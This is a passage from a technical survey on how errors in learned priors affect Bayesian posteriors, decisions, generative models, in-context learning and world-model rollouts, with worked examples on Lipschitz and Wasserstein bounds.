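whatever the value of x. The posterior variance is v/(v + 1) under either prior.

| Noise variance v | Bias | Squared error, correct prior | Squared error, learned prior | Squared error, no prior (predict z = x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 4.00 |

Precise observations reduce the bias, but they also make a prior less necessary. At v = 0.25, the wrong prior is worse than no prior at all, which is called negative transfer. At v = 4, the wrong prior still helps because the observation alone is even less reliable. The errors with and without the prior are equal at v = 3.

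Several observations of the same latent have the same effect as a single, more precise observation. With n observations the bias is 2v/(v + n), so for v = 4 it falls from 1.6 with one observation to 0.4 with 16.

A prior that is too narrow takes more observations to correct. If the learned prior is N(0, 0.25) and v = 1, the average bias after one observation is 1.6, but the model's posterior standard deviation is only 0.45. Reducing the bias to 0.4 takes 16 observations, compared with 4 for the prior with variance 1. A prior that is too narrow increases error even when its centre is right. With a learned prior of N(2, 0.25), the squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.50 under the correct prior, and the model's posterior variance is only 0.20. If the prior gives zero probability to the true latent and its surroundings, no number of observations can correct it.

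### How prior error carries over to the posterior

Let p be the true prior, q the learned one, and Z the evidence under p. For any event A, the two posterior probabilities differ by

p(A | x) − q(A | x) = (1/Z) · Σ [p(z) − q(z)] · P(x | z) · [1_A(z) − q(A | x)],

where the sum runs over all z, and 1_A(z) is 1 if z lies in A and 0 otherwise. The factor that multiplies p(z) − q(z) varies over a range no wider than the largest likelihood of x under any latent. A sum of this kind is at most that range times the total variation between p and q, so

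TV(posteriors) ≤ (largest likelihood ÷ Z) · TV(priors).

The same argument works with the evidence under q, so one may use whichever is larger.

The constant is large when the latents that have most of the prior probability explain the observation badly. Suppose that 98% of target patients are healthy and 2% have disease A, while the learned prior gives the 2% to disease B and nothing to A. The priors differ by only 0.02 in total variation. Both diseases always produce a shadow on the film, and healthy lungs never do. When a shadow appears, the correct diagnosis is A, but the learned prior leads to B with certainty. The evidence is 0.02 and the largest likelihood is 1, so the constant is 50 and the bound is 50 × 0.02 = 1, which equals the actual error.

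Such observations are rare, which limits the average damage. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that the total variation between the posteriors, averaged over observations that the true prior generates, is at most twice the total variation ε between the priors:

1. Changing the prior while keeping the likelihood changes the joint distribution of latent and observation by exactly ε.
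2. The distribution of the observations alone therefore changes by at most ε.
3. Consider a hybrid distribution with the true frequencies of observations and the wrong posteriors. It lies within ε of the wrong joint distribution by step 2, and that lies ε from the true one by step 1. The hybrid is therefore at most 2ε from the true joint distribution, and this distance equals the average difference between the posteriors.

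In the example, the average is 0.02 because the posteriors agree on every film without a shadow. A small error in the prior is therefore harmless for most inputs, but it can completely change the answer for an unusual one.

### The Wasserstein version

Total variation is a poor measure for many generative models. A network that turns 100 random numbers into an image of 50,000 pixels can produce only images on a thin surface in pixel space. The total variation between the network's output distribution and any smooth distribution of images is therefore 1, even if every image it produces is very close to a real one.

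Hosseini and Huang (2026), in *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, therefore use Wasserstein distances. They prove that

W1(posteriors) ≤ C(x) · W2(priors).

W2 is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and it is never smaller than W1. The proof needs W2 because the likelihood may grow steeper as latents move away from the origin. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates the average squared steepness, which goes into C(x), from the average squared distance. Earlier versions required the likelihood to have a single global Lipschitz constant, which even an ordinary squared-error model lacks.

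The denominator of C(x) contains the evidence under each prior as a factor, so C(x) grows quickly when the observation is improbable. Suppose the true prior puts 99.9% of its probability at 0 and 0.1% at 10, but the learned generator always produces 0. W1 between the priors is 0.01 and W2 is 0.32. If x = 10 with noise variance 1, the correct posterior is almost entirely at 10, while the learned posterior stays at 0. The posteriors are 10 apart, a thousand times the W1 distance between the priors. The evidence under the learned prior is proportional to e^(−50), so C(x) is very large.

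C(x) can also be very large even when the posteriors are closer together than the priors. In the Gaussian example with v = 1 and x = 2, Hosseini and Huang's formula for Gaussian noise gives a constant of about 900,000. W2 between the priors is 2, so the bound is about 1.8 million, but the posteriors are only 1 apart. Most of the excess arises because the formula replaces the evidence with a simpler lower bound. With the exact evidence, the bound on the distance between the posteriors is still about 300.

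Hosseini and Huang average this formula over observations to get a bound that holds if the observations have sufficiently light tails. But the constant in their bound grows like e^(2x²/v), and the tails of Gaussian noise shrink only like e^(−x²/(2v)), so with Gaussian noise the average is infinite for every prior. The total-variation result of Simchowitz and colleagues does not have this problem.

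For a fixed observation and a bounded constant, the theorem implies that halving the prior error halves the bound on the posterior error. Hosseini and Huang tested this on three distributions in the plane, shaped like a spiral, a pinwheel and a checkerboard. They trained generative adversarial networks with more data, wider layers or longer training, and compared the prior and posterior errors after one noisy measurement of the horizontal coordinate. In all nine combinations, the posterior error fell at least as fast as the prior error. For the spiral, the fitted trends imply that 32 times as much data reduced the prior error to 35% of its initial value and the posterior error to 29%. They used only one observed value, at the origin, so the experiment does not test the constant for improbable data.

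The learned prior can be wrong for two reasons, and the triangle inequality separates them:

W2(target prior, learned prior) ≤ W2(target prior, source prior) + W2(source prior, learned prior).

More source data reduces only the last term, and slowly. Hosseini and Huang bound this term by the error of the best available generator plus a sampling term of order N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training samples and d > 4 is the dimension. In 10 dimensions, halving the sampling term requires 1,024 times as many samples.

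### From a wrong posterior to a costly decision

A posterior matters because people use it to make decisions. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) uses the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs h and each unit of unmet demand costs b. The best order is the b/(b + h) quantile of the demand distribution, so a forecast that is too low leads to an order that is too small.

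For any order, the cost changes by at most max(b, h) when demand changes by one unit. By duality, its expected value under the forecast and under the true distribution differs by at most max(b, h) · W1. The seller picks the order that looks cheapest under the forecast. This can understate the cost of the chosen order and overstate the cost of the best one, so

extra cost ≤ 2 · max(b, h) · W1(forecast, truth).

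Suppose demand is the latent z in the Gaussian example, with v = 1, b = 3 and h = 1. The W1 distance between the posteriors is 1, so the bound on the extra cost is 6. The actual extra cost is about 1.05, which more than doubles the unavoidable cost of 0.90.

### Generative priors in inverse problems

An inverse problem is the task of recovering a signal from indirect, noisy measurements, such as an image from a scanner's readings. A generator G trained on typical signals can serve as the prior because it turns random numbers z into plausible signals G(z).

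Hosseini and Huang give an example in which the prior is right but the data are weak. They estimated the permeability of a porous material from fluid pressures at 300 points. The true permeability pattern was a handwritten 3, and they trained the generator on handwritten digits. With noise at 20% of the signal, the posterior samples included 3, 8, 2 and 5, and their mean did not match the true digit. With 10% noise, the mean was close to the true image. If the true pattern had not been a digit, the samples would still have looked like digits, because this generator produces little else.

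That limitation has a simple measure, the distance from the true signal s to the generator's range:

d = the smallest value of ‖G(z) − s‖ over all z.

Suppose the measurements are y = As + noise, where A is a matrix, and the algorithm chooses the ẑ whose output G(ẑ) fits y best. Let G(z°) be the generator's closest output to s. Three steps bound the error:

1. Assume that A does not magnify the gap between s and G(z°) by more than a factor c. Then G(z°) fits the measurements to within cd plus the size of the noise, and G(ẑ) must fit at least as well.
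2. The measurements of G(ẑ) and G(z°) therefore differ by at most 2cd + 2 · noise.
3. Assume also that A shrinks no distance between two generator outputs below a fraction γ of its original length. The outputs themselves then differ by at most the amount in step 2 divided by γ.

Adding the distance from G(z°) to s gives

‖G(ẑ) − s‖ ≤ (1 + 2c/γ) · d + (2/γ) · noise.

With c = 1 and γ = 0.5, the error bound is 5d + 4 · noise. Better sensors reduce the noise term but not d. Bora and colleagues (2017) proved a guarantee of this form for random linear measurements. An algorithm can achieve an error below d only if its output can lie outside the generator's range. The second assumption can also fail, for example when the measurements miss the one feature that separates two signals. Then γ is zero, and the choice between them depends only on the prior.

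Another approach draws a random sample from the posterior instead of looking for the best fit. In the Gaussian example with v = 1, a sample from the correct posterior has a squared error of 1.0, twice that of the posterior mean, because both the truth and the sample vary around the mean. With the wrong prior, the sample's error is 2.0. Jalal and colleagues (2021) analysed posterior sampling with a mismatched prior. Hosseini and Huang describe this line of work as guaranteeing recovery of the signal if the prior is close enough in a Wasserstein distance, but only for linear measurements. Their own theorem also covers nonlinear measurements, but it compares two posteriors and does not guarantee that either lies near the true signal.

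The theorem holds for any two priors with finite variance, so in principle it also covers diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. However, it assumes exact posterior sampling, and practical diffusion methods usually approximate the posterior. Their errors on shifted data then come from both the wrong prior and the inexact sampling.

### Latent generators and the decoder

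Many image generators learn their prior in a latent space. An encoder compresses real images into latents, a decoder learns to turn these latents back into images, and a separate generative model learns to produce new latents. When the system generates an image, the decoder receives latents from the generative model instead of the encoder. A latent mismatch is any difference between the distribution of the generated latents and that of the encoded ones.

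Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, bound its effect on image quality. They measure quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It describes real images and model images by 2,048 features each, fits a normal distribution to each set, and takes the squared W2 distance between the two. Lower is better. Let rFID be the value for images reconstructed from encoder latents, gFID the value for newly generated images, and latent FD the same kind of distance between the two latent distributions. Then

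√gFID ≤ √rFID + L · √(latent FD),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the decoder times that of the feature extractor.

The bound combines the triangle inequality with the encoder inequality that relates input distance to latent distance, applied here to the decoder. It assumes that both latent distributions are normal, which matters because latent FD compares only means and covariances. Suppose the encoder latents follow N(0, 1), the generated latents are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the decoder outputs |z|. Both latent distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so latent FD is 0. If reconstruction is perfect and the output is its own feature, the bound is also 0. But the generated outputs are always 1, while the real ones vary and average 0.80, so the gFID is 0.40.

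In tests with one fixed encoder and decoder, Fang and colleagues found that larger generative models had a smaller latent mismatch and a lower gFID. Latent FD fell from 103.6 for the smallest of three models to 91.6 for the largest, which reduces the mismatch term of the bound by only 6%. They state that the bound does not guarantee a lower gFID when latent FD falls, and three models are too few to establish a general relationship.

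Fang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell encoder latents from generated ones. It separated them much more easily after they had passed through the early layers of the decoder, with an AUC of 0.999, an effect the paper calls amplification. A deterministic decoder cannot increase the total variation between two distributions, so it must be stretching existing differences or making them easier for a linear classifier to detect.

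Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to generation quality. In one comparison across models, the rank correlation between rFID and gFID was −0.34. Fang and colleagues propose an intermediate test that adds noise to an encoder latent, has the generative model remove it, decodes the result and computes the FID. At a noise level of 0.8, the rank correlation with gFID was 0.99. Some of that correlation is expected, because at a noise level of 1 the procedure becomes ordinary generation. The latents produced this way each still correspond to a real image, so they can also be used to train the decoder. Retraining only the decoder on them improved the generated images at every model size tested.

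### Priors over tasks

Some systems face a series of tasks and use experience from earlier tasks as their prior for each new one. A news site, for example, may have ten chances to find out what a new reader likes. The standard model is a bandit problem, in which each action has an unknown average reward and the learner chooses one action in each of H rounds. In every round, Thompson sampling draws one set of average rewards from the posterior and takes the action with the highest average reward in that draw.

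Simchowitz and colleagues compare Thompson sampling under a learned prior with the same algorithm under the true prior. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two priors, and let the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most B.

1. In each round, the posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average, so the probabilities of the actions also differ by at most 2ε.
2. Over H rounds, the chance that the two versions ever choose differently is at most 2Hε, if one couples their random draws as closely as possible.
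3. Once they differ, the learner can lose at most B in each of the H rounds.

The expected loss from the wrong prior is therefore at most 2H²εB. With H = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.2. With ε = 0.05 it is 10, which is vacuous because the loss over ten rounds can never exceed 10. If average rewards have no fixed range but have light tails, the bound has the same form with an extra logarithmic factor.

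The H² factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is close to H²ε/2 when there are many more actions than rounds and ε is very small. The loss reaches this size if, in each round, there is a chance of about ε that the wrong prior misdirects the learner for all remaining rounds, since ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) is about H²ε/2. The bound is too pessimistic for a very long horizon, because a learner whose prior gives the true task some probability eventually learns that task.

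In this analysis, algorithms that use more posterior draws are more sensitive to a wrong prior. If a choice depends on n draws, the bound is n times as large as it is for one draw. One method, which simulates the next step before acting, can use more than 1,000 draws even with modest settings. Yet in one experiment, methods that looked ahead substantially outperformed Thompson sampling.

If the learner estimates the prior from earlier tasks, the error ε typically falls as one over the square root of the number of tasks. Doubling the horizon without increasing the loss requires cutting ε to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many tasks. The shape of the prior matters too. In a simulation with six actions whose rewards were correlated, the performance of a learner that estimated only the average rewards levelled off well below that of a learner that also estimated the correlations. After 5,000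 exploratory tasks, the learner that estimated both performed almost as well as one with the correct prior. These simulations drew every task from one distribution. If the target tasks come from a different distribution, adding source tasks only brings the learned prior closer to the wrong one.

Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, study such a shift. Their prior over a neural network's parameters is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction. If its centre moves a distance D and the loss lies between 0 and M, the average loss under the prior changes by at most

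M · D / (2σ).

The total variation between two such distributions is at most D/(2σ), which gives the result. With M = 1 and D = 0.2, the limit is 0.2 for σ = 0.5 and 1 for σ = 0.1, so a narrower prior is again more fragile. The bound applies to the loss before the model sees any target data.

Mäkinen and colleagues centre the prior according to a task's position on a map of causal mechanisms. When the position is unknown, they ask an expert which of two known tasks is more similar to the new one. In simulations where the model was given the true position, this prior helped at every level of shift, while a single global prior did more damage as the shift grew. A prior based on ordinary correlations was best at the smallest shift but became unreliable at larger ones.

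Results on medical records from the UK Biobank were more mixed. For heart attacks, a model trained only on the target disease reached an AUC of 0.704. Three standard transfer methods reached 0.695 to 0.701, and the new method with a simulated expert reached 0.677 to 0.693. The new method beat the target-only model only when it took the positions directly from a larger reference dataset, reaching 0.705 to 0.714. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. For two lung diseases, transfer improved on the target-only model.

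### In-context learning under task shift

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In a common theoretical account, pretraining gives the model a prior over tasks, and conditioning on the examples turns that prior into a posterior.

The density-ratio bound holds for tasks as well as inputs, with κ as the largest ratio of a task's frequency at test time to its frequency in pretraining. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that does not require overlap. Its bound on the excess risk has an extra term controlled by a lifted Wasserstein distance, which is the W1 distance between two distributions over tasks when the distance between two tasks is the W1 distance between their data distributions.

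Suppose each task is a line y = θx, observed equally often at x = −1 and x = 1. For two tasks with positive slopes θ and θ′, the distance between their data distributions is |θ − θ′|. If the slopes are uniform on [0, 1] in pretraining and on [1, 2] at test time, the lifted distance is 1, whereas κ is infinite. If the average loss on a task changes by at most L per unit of distance between tasks, then by duality the loss increases by at most L. As with single inputs, this finite bound depends on the loss remaining smooth beyond the training range. Liu and colleagues obtain regularity for transformers by assuming bounded inputs and weights and omitting positional encodings.

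Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, ask how quickly an ideal Bayesian model identifies one particular task θ* from n examples. Let π be the density of the pretraining tasks. They measure the error by a Rényi divergence of order ρ, between 0 and 1, which compares the data of the true task with the data of tasks drawn from the posterior. Per example, its average is at most

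(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) · log(1/π(θ*)) / n + a term of order (log n)/n.

The remainder depends little on the prior, so the effect of a bad prior shrinks as 1/n, like the bias in the Gaussian example. The size of the effect depends on how rare the task was in pretraining. The table gives log(1/π(θ*)) for a one-dimensional task under a normal prior and a Student t prior with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. Both priors have mean 0 and variance 1.

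| Task θ* | Normal prior | Student t prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |

The heavy-tailed prior is better very close to the centre, where its density has a higher peak, slightly worse at moderate distances such as 1 and 2, and much better far from the centre. At θ* = 6, reducing this term to the same level takes about 2.5 times as many examples with the normal prior. Heavy tails can also keep the density ratio bounded. If the test tasks follow N(3, 1), κ is infinite for the normal prior and about 110 for the Student prior. If π is zero around θ*, the error may not vanish even with an arbitrarily long prompt.

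### The cost of heavy tails

A broad prior is harder to learn because pretraining covers only N tasks, and with heavy tails a few extreme tasks can dominate the training loss. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the training loss and the loss on new tasks from the same distribution. Their bound shrinks as 1/√N, but for it to hold with probability 1 − δ for a small δ, it must include a factor δ^(−1/q), where q is the number of finite moments they can use. For δ = 0.01, this factor is 10 for a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (q = 2) and 1.7 for one with 10 (q = 9). Other terms also depend on q, so the ratio of these factors is only a rough guide to how much the bounds differ.

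A model trained on too few tasks may also memorise them and treat every prompt as one of the N tasks it saw in training. Its effective prior is then a set of isolated points, an extreme case of a prior that is too narrow.

To test the trade-off, Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression with up to 64 examples per prompt. They drew the pretraining tasks from Student distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom or from a normal distribution, all with the same variance, then tested the transformers on normally distributed tasks with increasingly shifted centres. With unlimited pretraining tasks, the lightest tails gave the lowest error under small shifts and heavier tails did so under large shifts, as in the table above. When they limited the number of pretraining tasks, the advantage of heavy tails under large shifts disappeared.

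The first part of this pattern also appeared when the models predicted the next value of a random process that keeps returning to a mean. That experiment also included a second set of distributions, whose tails all decay exponentially but at different rates, and heavier tails again helped under large shifts. All of these tasks are simulated, and the theory for rare tasks assumes a model that has learned the ideal Bayesian predictor, so the results show the direction of the effect in small transformers but not its size in a language model.

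The number of tasks needed also depends on how strongly the values within a prompt depend on one another, because dependent values each add less new information. In a further experiment, the models predicted processes with adjustable memory. Reducing the pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the squared error for a process with long memory, even without any shift, but barely changed it for one with short memory.

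## Measuring Lipschitz constants and latent distances

Computing the Wasserstein bound requires the head's Lipschitz constant L_h, the true rule's Lipschitz constant L_f, and the distance W1 between the latent distributions. Source data alone is not enough to measure L_f. L_h depends only on the trained network, and W1 only on the encoder and unlabelled inputs, but both are hard to measure at realistic sizes.

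### An upper limit from the weights

A network is a chain of simple functions, and the Lipschitz constant of a chain is at most the product of the constants of its links, a rule that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove in a review of the field. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Its constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. For m linear layers with ReLUs between them,

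L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_m‖.

The product of the layers' spectral norms takes little compute, and the limit it places on L holds for every possible input. It is usually much too high, because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Both spectral norms are 10, so their product is 100, but the two layers together return every positive input unchanged, and L is 1. The excess also compounds with depth. If each of 50 layers contributes a factor twice as large as it should, the product is too high by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

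Errors in the components' constants compound in the same way. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid and softmax activations, but the exact values are 1/4 and 1/2. For ten sigmoid layers, the correction lowers the product by a factor of about a million.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large network. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among these linear pieces. A network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active units.

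### A lower limit from data

The slope of the network at any input can't exceed its Lipschitz constant L, so the largest slope over a sample of inputs is a lower bound on L. For a network with several outputs, the slope is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all its partial derivatives. Dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs also gives a lower bound on L. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that this method gives lower, and therefore worse, estimates than the Jacobian.

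In a two-dimensional test with three classes, the product of norms was 389.1 and the lower limit, the largest slope at a training point, was 135.8. A search over a million points covering the whole input region found a slope of 144.2, only 6% above the lower limit. The network was steepest at the boundaries between classes, which ran close to the training points.

In *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, Bose (2022) compared pairs of test images for two small networks. The table shows the results beside the two-dimensional case.

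| Network and data | Product of norms | Largest slope in the sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| small ReLU network, points in the plane (Khromov and Singh) | 389 | 136 | 2.9 |
| fully connected network, handwritten digits (Bose) | 2,042 | 18.9 | 108 |
| convolutional network, CIFAR-10 photographs (Bose) | 733 | 2.25 | 326 |

For the digits network, Bose also computed a tighter upper limit with semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that accounts for how the activations behave. This limit was 800.5, still 42 times the largest observed slope. For the CIFAR-10 network, the method needed more computing power than was available.

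The gap is far larger for deep networks. Khromov and Singh examined ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, on 200,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The two limits differed by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, and the product of norms was already around 10²⁷ before training. Computing even the lower limit on all 1.2 million photographs would take nearly as much work as training the network.

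### Why the lower limit cannot certify anything

The largest observed slope is only the largest value found so far, although Bose calls it the actual Lipschitz constant. In another CIFAR-10 measurement, where the product of norms was 727, the largest slope within a batch averaged 7.1 for batches of 50 images and 17.9 for batches of 2,000. The largest slope in any batch was 19.3.

Khromov and Singh argue more cautiously that the lower limit is close to the effective constant, the steepest slope on or very near the data distribution. To test this on a smaller network, ResNet18, they took the 1,000 photographs with the largest slopes and blended them into a million new images. The slopes on the blends were larger, but by less than a factor of 2.

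However, blends lie between known images, and a shifted target may lie beyond them. Suppose a head outputs 0 for latents up to 1, rises linearly to 1 at 1.01, and then stays at 1. If the source latents all lie below 1, every observed slope is 0, so the estimate is L = 0 although the true constant is 100. This estimate implies that no shift can change the prediction, but a shift to a target latent of 1.02 changes it from 0 to 1.

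The product of norms gives a valid limit, but usually one too large to be useful. For Bose's digits network and a W1 distance of 0.01 between the inputs, it allows the average output to change by 20. The observed slope suggests a limit of 0.19, which looks useful but isn't valid. With unlabelled target inputs, one can avoid this problem for the head alone by running the network on them and measuring directly how much its outputs change. These inputs don't help with L_f.

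### Why attention has no global constant

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes as input a list of vectors called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the simplest version, the weight that token x gives to token y is proportional to the exponential of their dot product.

Take three one-dimensional tokens at −t, 0 and t. The middle token gives all three the same weight, so its output is 0. If it moves by a small amount δ, its weights tilt towards the token on that side, and the output becomes approximately

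δ · (1 + 2t²) / 3.

The slope is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit as the outer tokens move apart, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

The Lipschitz constant becomes finite when the input domain is bounded. If we change only the query, the token that sets the weights, and hold the averaged tokens fixed, the slope equals the weighted variance of the averaged tokens. This variance is at most R² when no token has norm greater than R. The guarantee then depends on R, and we can use unlabelled data to check whether target inputs stay within this bound.

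*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) constructs an attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The layer multiplies each token y by a matrix A, averages the results using the attention weights, and subtracts η times that average from the query x. In one dimension, the layer's slope with respect to x is 1 − ηV, where V is the variance of the Ay values under the attention weights. If M is the largest size of any Ay, V lies between 0 and M², so an η between 0 and 2/M² keeps the slope between −1 and 1. The same argument works in several dimensions, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

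For a fixed query, the output also has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the other tokens when W1 measures the distance between two sets of tokens. Moving one of n tokens by a distance d produces a set within W1 distance d/n of the original, so altering a single token has little effect in a long input. Furuya and colleagues prove that deep networks of such layers can approximate any function that meets similar smoothness conditions on a bounded domain. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

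### Transformers with an enforced constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models whose upper limit on L stays finite throughout training. They changed the standard design in several ways:

- After every training step, they reduce any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen maximum.
- A standard transformer adds each layer's output to its input, which can double the constant at every layer even if the layer itself has a constant of 1. They take a weighted average of input and output instead.
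- They divide the dot products in attention by the number of dimensions d instead of √d, which gives attention a constant of 1 when the tokens have unit size.
- They remove layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its own size and is therefore very steep near zero.

The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of held-out tokens that the model predicts correctly.

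| Upper limit on L | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (standard model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The model that matched the standard one needed four times as much training data, and its Lipschitz bound is useless as a guarantee. The bound is probably also very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, so its layers were operating far from their worst case.

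Limiting the Lipschitz constant reduced performance less on smaller problems. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a limit below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. On CIFAR-10, a three-layer network with a limit of 15.2 matched the accuracy of one with a limit of 7,619, about 45%, and stayed accurate under larger deliberate distortions of the images.

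### A smaller constant can fit worse

A small L does not by itself restrict which class a model chooses. Newhouse and colleagues cite the observation that dividing all of a classifier's scores by L gives a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that makes the same choices. In exact arithmetic, dividing the scores of their most accurate constrained model by 10²⁶³ would lower its limit to 10 and leave its accuracy at 39.5%. But the gaps between the scores, and with them the margin γ in the classification bound, would shrink by the same factor, so the ratio L_h/γ would not improve.

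When the outputs have a fixed scale, a smaller constant does limit the fit. Suppose the source has two equally common latents, a distance m apart, with labels 0 and 1. A head with constant L_h can rise by at most L_h · m between them, so its average absolute error is at least (1 − L_h · m)/2. The true rule has L_f = 1/m. If the rule is the same in both domains and the head fits as well as its constant allows, the bound on the target risk is

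(1 − L_h · m)/2 + (L_h + 1/m) · W1.

With m = 0.5 and W1 = 0.1, the bound is 0.70 for a constant head (L_h = 0), 0.55 for a head with L_h = 1, and 0.40 for a head with L_h = 2 that fits the source perfectly. Smoothing the head therefore makes the bound worse in this example. Lowering L_h by one unit raises the first term by m/2 and reduces the second by W1, so smoothing improves the bound only if W1 is greater than m/2, by which point the bound has reached 1 and is vacuous.

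### Errors that feed back into the model

World models predict how an environment will change. Many encode the current observation as a latent and then predict each new latent from the previous prediction, so every error becomes part of the next input. Let ẑ be the predicted latent, z the correct one, and e_k the distance between them after k steps.

1. Suppose the model errs by at most ε in a single step when it starts from the correct latent z.
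2. It actually starts from ẑ, a distance e_k away. If its transition function has Lipschitz constant L, this changes its output by at most L · e_k.
3. Therefore e_{k+1} ≤ L · e_k + ε.

Starting without error and repeating this K times gives

e_K ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

The table uses ε = 0.01. The last column gives the typical error in a one-dimensional linear system if the errors at each step are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, so that they partly cancel.

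| L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps | Typical error after 50 steps if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 2.6 |

The bound levels off at ε/(1 − L) when L < 1 and grows exponentially when L > 1. After ten steps, the bounds for L below, equal to and above 1 still look similar. Under distribution shift, ε must be the one-step error on target latents, which may be larger than the error measured on the source.

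A transition with L well below 1 is inaccurate when the real system keeps states apart. With L = 0.9, the distance between any two latents shrinks to at most about 0.5% of its initial value after 50 steps. If the real system keeps two states a distance d apart, the model can place them at most 0.9d apart after one step. Its errors on the two states then add up to at least 0.1d, so ε can't be small.

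### Drift measured in world models

Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured how much trained latent models stretch distances over 20 steps. They ran pairs of latents through the model and recorded the 95th percentile of the ratio of final to initial distance. They then added a training term that penalises the difference between predicted and correct latents up to 20 steps ahead, and measured again.

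| Data | Stretch without the extra term | Stretch with it |
|---|---|---|
| videos of moving digits | 4.96 | 1.01 |
| simulated pendulum | 2.51 | 1.74 |
| simulated pole balanced on a cart | 2.96 | 3.17 |
| videos of people moving (KTH) | 3.32 | 1.54 |

Bhand and Joshi stress that these figures are not certificates. Of the sampled pairs, 5% stretched more, and other pairs may stretch even further. The figures do give a lower bound on the one-step constant L, because no ratio over 20 steps can exceed L²⁰. A stretch of 4.96 therefore implies that L is at least 1.08. At that minimum, the recurrence allows an error of nearly 50ε after 20 steps, compared with 20ε at L = 1.

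On the moving digits, the extra term also cut the squared prediction error at step 20 from 0.365 to 0.177. It's unclear whether the smaller stretch caused this improvement, since the term directly rewards accurate predictions 20 steps ahead. The error was 0.177 at every weight tested, while the average stretch varied between 1.01 and 1.12. On the pendulum, the error was near 0.0001 whether or not the stretch was reduced. Bhand and Joshi also report that they found no evidence that less stretching improves control when they used the pendulum model for planning.

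Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, directly compare estimated and measured growth. Their models describe a system as 50 nodes joined by edges and predict eight numbers for each node, with no learned latent in between. They estimate L as the product of the weight norms and the spectral radius of the graph's adjacency matrix, which records which nodes are joined. For undirected graphs like these, the spectral radius equals the spectral norm.

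The estimates ranged from 8.7 for nodes in a chain to 225 for a graph in which every node is joined to every other. Compounded over 28 steps, even 8.7 would allow an error to grow by a factor of about 10²⁶, but the measured error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32. The slope of its logarithm was between −0.0075 and 0.0008 per step, and the graph with the highest estimate had the lowest error at step 32.

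Part of the gap arises because the estimate uses the unnormalised adjacency matrix, whose spectral norm is 49 for the fully connected graph, while the example transition that Song and Cai write out uses a normalised one, whose norm is 1. With the normalised matrix, the estimate of 225 would fall to 4.6 and the estimate of 8.7 to about 4.4. These values would still allow enormous growth, whereas small disturbances that Song and Cai injected into the models died out when the edges were fixed. The rest of the gap arises because a product of norms usually exceeds the actual slopes.

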